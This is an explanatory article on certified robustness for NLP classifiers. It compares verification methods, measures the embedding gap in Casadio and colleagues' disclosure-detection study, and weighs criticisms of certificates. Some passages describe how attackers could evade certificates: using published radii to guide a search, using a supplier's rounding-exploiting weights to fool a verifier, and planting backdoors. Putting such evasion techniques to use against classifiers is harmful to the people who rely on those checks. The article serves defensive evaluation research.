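| Tightness | Loose on ordinary networks, because each unit's range ignores the others; often tight after certified training, which favours networks that suit the bounds | Much tighter on ordinary networks, because shared inputs cancel; looser with depth, because errors from curved functions add up | Tight where factors in a product share symbols, because their effects cancel; looser with depth, because each approximation adds error | Does not loosen with depth, because the proof uses only votes; conservative, because it must allow for the most fragile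 model with those votes |
| Training cost | Two to four times the usual time per pass, because training also computes bounds; more passes, because the boxes widen gradually | Higher than for intervals, because the method traces linear functions through many layers | High, because every unit carries a coefficient for each symbol | Close to ordinary training, because the model learns from noisy copies without computing bounds |
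| Cost at use | About 5 milliseconds per review on a CNN, because one pass of bounds is enough | Seconds to minutes per query on a small transformer, because each layer needs its own bounds | Moderate on small networks, because one forward pass is enough; rises steeply with depth, because symbols accumulate | Thousands of passes per text, because the vote shares need a large sample |
| Largest text model | About 10⁵ parameters, because ranges widen with every layer | About 10⁷, because tighter bounds survive more layers | About 10⁶, because the coefficients fill the memory | About 10⁸ with a sound proof, because the proof does not depend on the network's size |
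| Perturbation sets | Synonyms, typos and some deletions, because boxes can enclose short lists of options | Embedding balls and limited synonym swaps, because a linear function's worst case over these sets is easy to find | Embedding balls and synonyms at every word, because a zonotope can enclose both | Synonyms, arbitrary words, insertions, deletions and reordering, because developers can match the noise to the edit |
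| Guarantee | Deterministic, for the trained network, because the bounds enclose every possible output | Deterministic, for the trained network, because the linear bounds hold for every permitted input | Deterministic, for the trained network, because the symbols cover every approximation error | Probabilistic, for the smoothed classifier, because the vote shares come from a sample |

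## What can a certified classifier still get wrong?

The practical value of a certificate depends on what its perturbation set contains. Synonym lists are a poor fit for the chatbot-disclosure task, R-U-A-Robot, because "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are requests for the same information, but no swap of synonyms turns one into the other. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify their classifier on regions of its sentence encoder's embedding space.

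The encoder maps every sentence to a vector, but most vectors correspond to no sentence, and nobody can list the sentences whose vectors fall in a given region. This mismatch between regions and real sentences is called the embedding gap. In the worst case, the only sentence in a verified region is the one it was built around.

A region can also contain sentences that need a different label. The language model Vicuna rephrased a question in the disclosure data, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropping the question of whether the chatbot is a machine. If the vectors for both sentences lie in the same verified region, the classifier provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them.

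### Small regions, few sentences

Casadio and colleagues measure the gap with three percentages. Verifiability is the share of regions on which a verifier proves that the label stays constant. Generalisability is the share of newly generated rewordings whose vectors fall inside the regions. Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of another class.

The study compared two kinds of region in a space of 30 coordinates. The first is a cube around each question that extends 0.005 or 0.05 along each coordinate (an $\ell_\infty$ ball). The second is a box around a question and several altered versions of it, rotated to fit them more closely. The altered versions of disclosure questions have words deleted, repeated, reordered or changed in form, while those of medical questions are paraphrases from a language model called Polyjuice.

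The table shows results, in per cent, for an ordinarily trained network. ERAN and Marabou are verifiers. The last column is based on 144,500 altered disclosure questions and 11,209 altered medical ones.

| Task and region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Altered questions inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, cube of 0.005 | 88.67 | – | 1.95 |
| Disclosure, cube of 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
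| Disclosure, box around word edits | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical, cube of 0.005 | 97.86 | – | 0.09 |
| Medical, cube of 0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
| Medical, box around paraphrases | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

Nearly all the smallest medical cubes pass verification, but together they contain only ten of the 11,209 altered questions. The boxes pass more often than the larger cubes and contain more altered sentences, though only 28 more on medical questions. Size does not explain their higher pass rate, since their average volume is larger than that of those cubes. The boxes extend mainly in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence, while a cube extends equally in all directions.

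The last column counts every region, whether or not a verifier proved anything about it. The 47.67% for disclosure therefore covers all the boxes, although Marabou verified fewer than one in eight of them. The test questions also come partly from the same kinds of edit as the boxes, so they are more likely than a real user's wording to fall inside one.

A later experiment mixed typos, word edits and Vicuna paraphrases, and its coverage figures appear to include only verified regions. With the best encoder and special training, these regions contained 70.6% of altered medical questions but only 21.65% of altered disclosure questions. The classifier recognised about 94% of altered disclosure questions in the test set, so it classified most of them correctly without a proof.

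A chatbot could check at run time whether a message falls inside a verified box, with only a rotation and 60 comparisons. But it could then disclose its identity whenever a message fell inside a box, and would need no proof about the network. Casadio and colleagues suggest using the boxes and the classifier together, so that the classifier can catch questions outside the boxes.

### What training and a complete verifier add

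Adversarial training, which searches each region for the worst points and trains on them, makes more regions verifiable. Training on the word-edit boxes raised the share of those boxes that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12%. For medical questions, training on the Polyjuice boxes raised the share from 61.57% to 82.24%. Adding the altered sentences to the training data without such a search lowered the shares to 11.30% and 38.22%, respectively.

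The results of Casadio and colleagues only partly support their view that the improvement comes mainly from meaning-based regions. Training on plain cubes of 0.05 reached 41.93% on the disclosure boxes and 66.22% on the medical ones. Most of the disclosure gain therefore comes from adversarial training in general, while the Polyjuice boxes made a large difference for medical questions.

Training also made the disclosure classifier raise more false alarms. In the later experiment, its recall (the share of disclosure questions it flags) rose from 91.29% to 98.94%, but its precision (the share of flagged messages that are disclosure questions) fell from 95.68% to 85.07%. With the largest encoder, precision fell to 63.05%. A classifier that flagged every message would pass verification on every region, because the regions surround only questions that it should flag. Verifiability can therefore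 mislead readers who don't also know the precision.

The choice of verifier matters as much as the training. ERAN uses linear relaxations and is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a property that holds because its bounds are too loose. Marabou is an exact solver, so it is complete. On the disclosure network trained with word-edit boxes, ERAN verified 10.75% of the boxes and Marabou 45.12%, so ERAN missed about three quarters of those that Marabou verified.

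On the medical network trained with Polyjuice boxes, ERAN verified 57.36% of the boxes, Marabou 82.24%, and αβ-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, 88.41%. Marabou and αβ-CROWN are both complete verifiers, so their results can differ only if one of them stops early. Marabou probably ran out of time on some boxes. The shape of the regions also affects how many can be verified. CORA, an incomplete verifier, verified 29.10% of them as boxes and 55.73% as zonotopes.

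Even a complete verifier can return a counterexample that is a vector no sentence produces. A failed verification therefore doesn't show that a user could fool the classifier, and a successful one may apply to a region containing few of the inputs users write.

### Do the permitted changes preserve the label?

The measured embedding error was very low. In the worst case, three of 3,400 disclosure regions contained a sentence of the other class, and no medical region did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?"

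This figure is probably far too low, because it counts only variants of sentences that the dataset already labels as negative. It misses paraphrases of genuine disclosure questions that changed the meaning, which the boxes enclose by construction. Two annotators checked 50 Vicuna paraphrases from the disclosure data. One judged that 20% no longer fit the label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. If each of five paraphrases had an independent 20% chance of no longer fitting the label, about two thirds of the boxes would contain at least one such paraphrase.

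Casadio and colleagues filter out paraphrases whose vectors are too far from the original's, which removed a third of the paraphrases for disclosure questions. But the filter uses the encoder to measure similarity, and the accuracy of that measure is one of the things in doubt. Annotators also often disagreed about which paraphrases had changed class, so the error rate is uncertain.

Synonym lists raise the same problem. Jia and colleagues give the example of replacing "best" with "better" in a film review, which leaves a favourable review favourable. But Casadio and colleagues warn that in natural language inference, replacing "good" with "best" can change the right answer. "Anna wore her good shoes to the wedding" implies that "Anna wore her good shoes", but not that "Anna wore her best shoes".

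Suppose a classifier correctly labels the first pair and has a certificate that covers the swap. If $y$ stands for the right label, then

$$f(x') = f(x) = y(x) \neq y(x').$$

The certificate then proves that the classifier misclassifies $x'$. The example still counts as a success in certified accuracy, which is computed as if the original label were correct for every member of the set.

Jia and colleagues chose their substitution lists so that the correct label would probably stay the same. They cite earlier tests in which people gave altered texts the same label as the originals. Those people could judge only a small sample, while the certificate covers every permitted combination of substitutions. Certified accuracy on SNLI may therefore include pairs for which some permitted variant has a different correct label.

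These lists also connect "good" to "bad" through a chain of neighbours. If a classifier had a certificate at every text along such a chain, it would have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label. A classifier that distinguishes them must therefore lack a certificate somewhere on every chain of permitted substitutions between them.

### What if the attacker uses another list?

Zeng and colleagues object that synonym certificates assume defenders know how attackers choose substitute words. Some attacks use tables with up to 50 synonyms per word, some generate candidates with a language model, and others change characters within a word, as in "fo0tba1l". Jia and colleagues' lists, which have at most eight substitutes per word, cannot cover all of these.

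The defender's list can contain extra words, as long as it includes every word the attacker will use. But a longer list usually lowers certified accuracy, and no practical list includes every misspelling.

A certificate can instead cover attacks that replace a limited number of words with anything. Masking and random deletion both give such certificates, but typically for only a few words of a news item or review, whereas an interval certificate covers synonym substitutions at every position.

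For a 200-word review and a 50,000-word vocabulary, replacing any two words gives about 5 × 10¹³ versions, compared with 10³¹ for the synonym set of the median IMDB review. The two-word set is smaller, but it includes misspellings and unlisted synonyms that the synonym set omits, as well as changes that reverse the meaning. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as one that people would still label the same way as the original, but their certificate guarantees the same prediction for every replacement, even one that reverses the meaning.

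Adding words to a list therefore addresses the objection about unknown lists by protecting against more attackers, but it worsens the problem with labels because the list then admits more changes that should alter the prediction.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They discuss certification in general, not only for text classifiers, and warn that it may offer "more security theater than actual security".

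An attacked input can also receive a certificate, whether it is a text or an image. Researchers normally certify clean test texts whose correct labels they know, but a deployed spam filter receives messages that someone may already have altered. If the filter labels an altered message "not spam" by a wide margin, the message can have a large certified radius. The certificate then guarantees that the wrong label will stay the same under any further change within that radius.

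The certificate can still be informative if the defender knows a limit on the attack. An original text within the certified radius would have received the same label, as with the spam email in the *CERT-ED* experiments. This works for edit distance because it is the same in both directions.

Synonym lists are often asymmetric. A rare word may have "film" among its eight nearest neighbours without being among the eight nearest neighbours of "film". An attacker can then replace the rare word with "film", but a certificate for the received text doesn't cover changing it back. The defender would have to certify against a reversed list, which contains every word that the received word could have replaced. Even the reversed list gives no protection against a spammer who writes a message from scratch, because that message has no original.

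Cullen and colleagues also point out that a classifier with the same vote shares for every input would certify every input and be useless. Measuring certified accuracy on a labelled test set would reveal the problem, because the classifier's mistakes lower the score, but a user who sees only the certificate for one message cannot make this check.

Certificates may also help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists. Suppose a text filter publishes a radius of four words. An attacker then knows that at least five edits are needed and can keep any edit that reduces the radius to three. The radius gives the attacker a score to guide the search, which a filter that returns only labels would not provide. The guarantee still holds whatever the attacker knows, and defenders can avoid the leak by keeping certificates private, as Cullen and colleagues recommend.

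They also warn about attackers who measure changes differently from the certificate. A certificate of radius $r_p$ in the $\ell_p$ norm guarantees an $\ell_q$ radius of only

$$r_q = \min\big(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\big)\, r_p,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. For a 200-word review with 300 coordinates per word, $d$ is 60,000, so an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.004. Text attackers can avoid the norms altogether by inserting a word, which no substitution certificate covers. Edit-distance certificates close this particular gap, and Cullen and colleagues name edit distance as a direction worth pursuing. None of these certificates covers backdoors, which an attacker plants during training so that a chosen phrase later triggers the wrong label.

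Cullen and colleagues argue that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other safeguards. This is their response to the argument that defenders could make for certification, that partial protection is still protection. They give no measurements of how people who deploy classifiers interpret certificates, so their concern is plausible but not established.

Some evidence supports the reply, since certified training can improve a classifier even if nobody reads the certificates. On IMDB, it made Jia and colleagues' networks far more accurate under attack. Zeng and colleagues add that defences trained against known attacks often fail against stronger ones, which is the problem that proofs are meant to solve. Jia and colleagues say the kind of robustness they guarantee is necessary but not sufficient for understanding language.

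The position paper's criticisms therefore apply more strongly to using a certificate to judge a particular message than to using certificates to compare classifiers on labelled data with a stated perturbation set.

### When the guarantee itself fails

Deterministic proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Suppose $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1 and a network computes

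$$\text{margin} = \big((x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216\big) - 0.5.$$

With exact arithmetic, the margin is $x - 0.5$, which is at least 0.4, so a verifier would certify the prediction. In single precision, the addition rounds $x$ away and the program computes a margin of −0.5, which flips the label.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like these, but a dishonest supplier could build them into a model to get it past a verifier. Smaller errors can also accumulate. When a unit adds up $n$ products $a_j x_j$, the rounding error in the sum is at most roughly

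$$n \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \sum_j |a_j x_j|.$$

For 60,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, this limit is 0.36. The actual error is usually much smaller because roundings in opposite directions partly cancel, but a proof must cover the worst case.

Rounding errors can also make the verifier's own bounds wrong. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up makes them valid for exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed program, the verifier must also add an allowance for the network's rounding. This allowance must hold for any order of addition, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

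Smoothing can fail through sampling error, both when the certificate is computed (at the stated error rate) and when the classifier is used. Suppose a certificate correctly guarantees that the right label keeps more than half of the true vote after an attack, and the label's actual share is 51%. If the deployed filter classifies only 100 copies to save time, the right label gets fewer than 50 votes about 38% of the time, so an attacker who can resubmit the message will soon get it through. With 10,000 copies, the right label gets less than half the votes about 2% of the time. The filter can also block any message with a close vote, though this causes more false alarms.

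A more basic mistake is to certify the smoothed classifier and then deploy the base classifier because it needs thousands of times less computation. The smoothed classifier's vote gives almost no information about how the base classifier labels the full text. If the noise independently deletes each word of a 40-word news item with probability 0.9, a copy contains the whole item with probability $10^{-40}$, so the base classifier could label every sampled copy correctly and still mislabel the full item.

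Later changes to a system can void a deterministic certificate in the same way. Retraining the network or compressing its weights produces a different function, which needs a new proof. In the disclosure system, replacing the sentence encoder moves every sentence to a new vector, which may lie outside the verified boxes.
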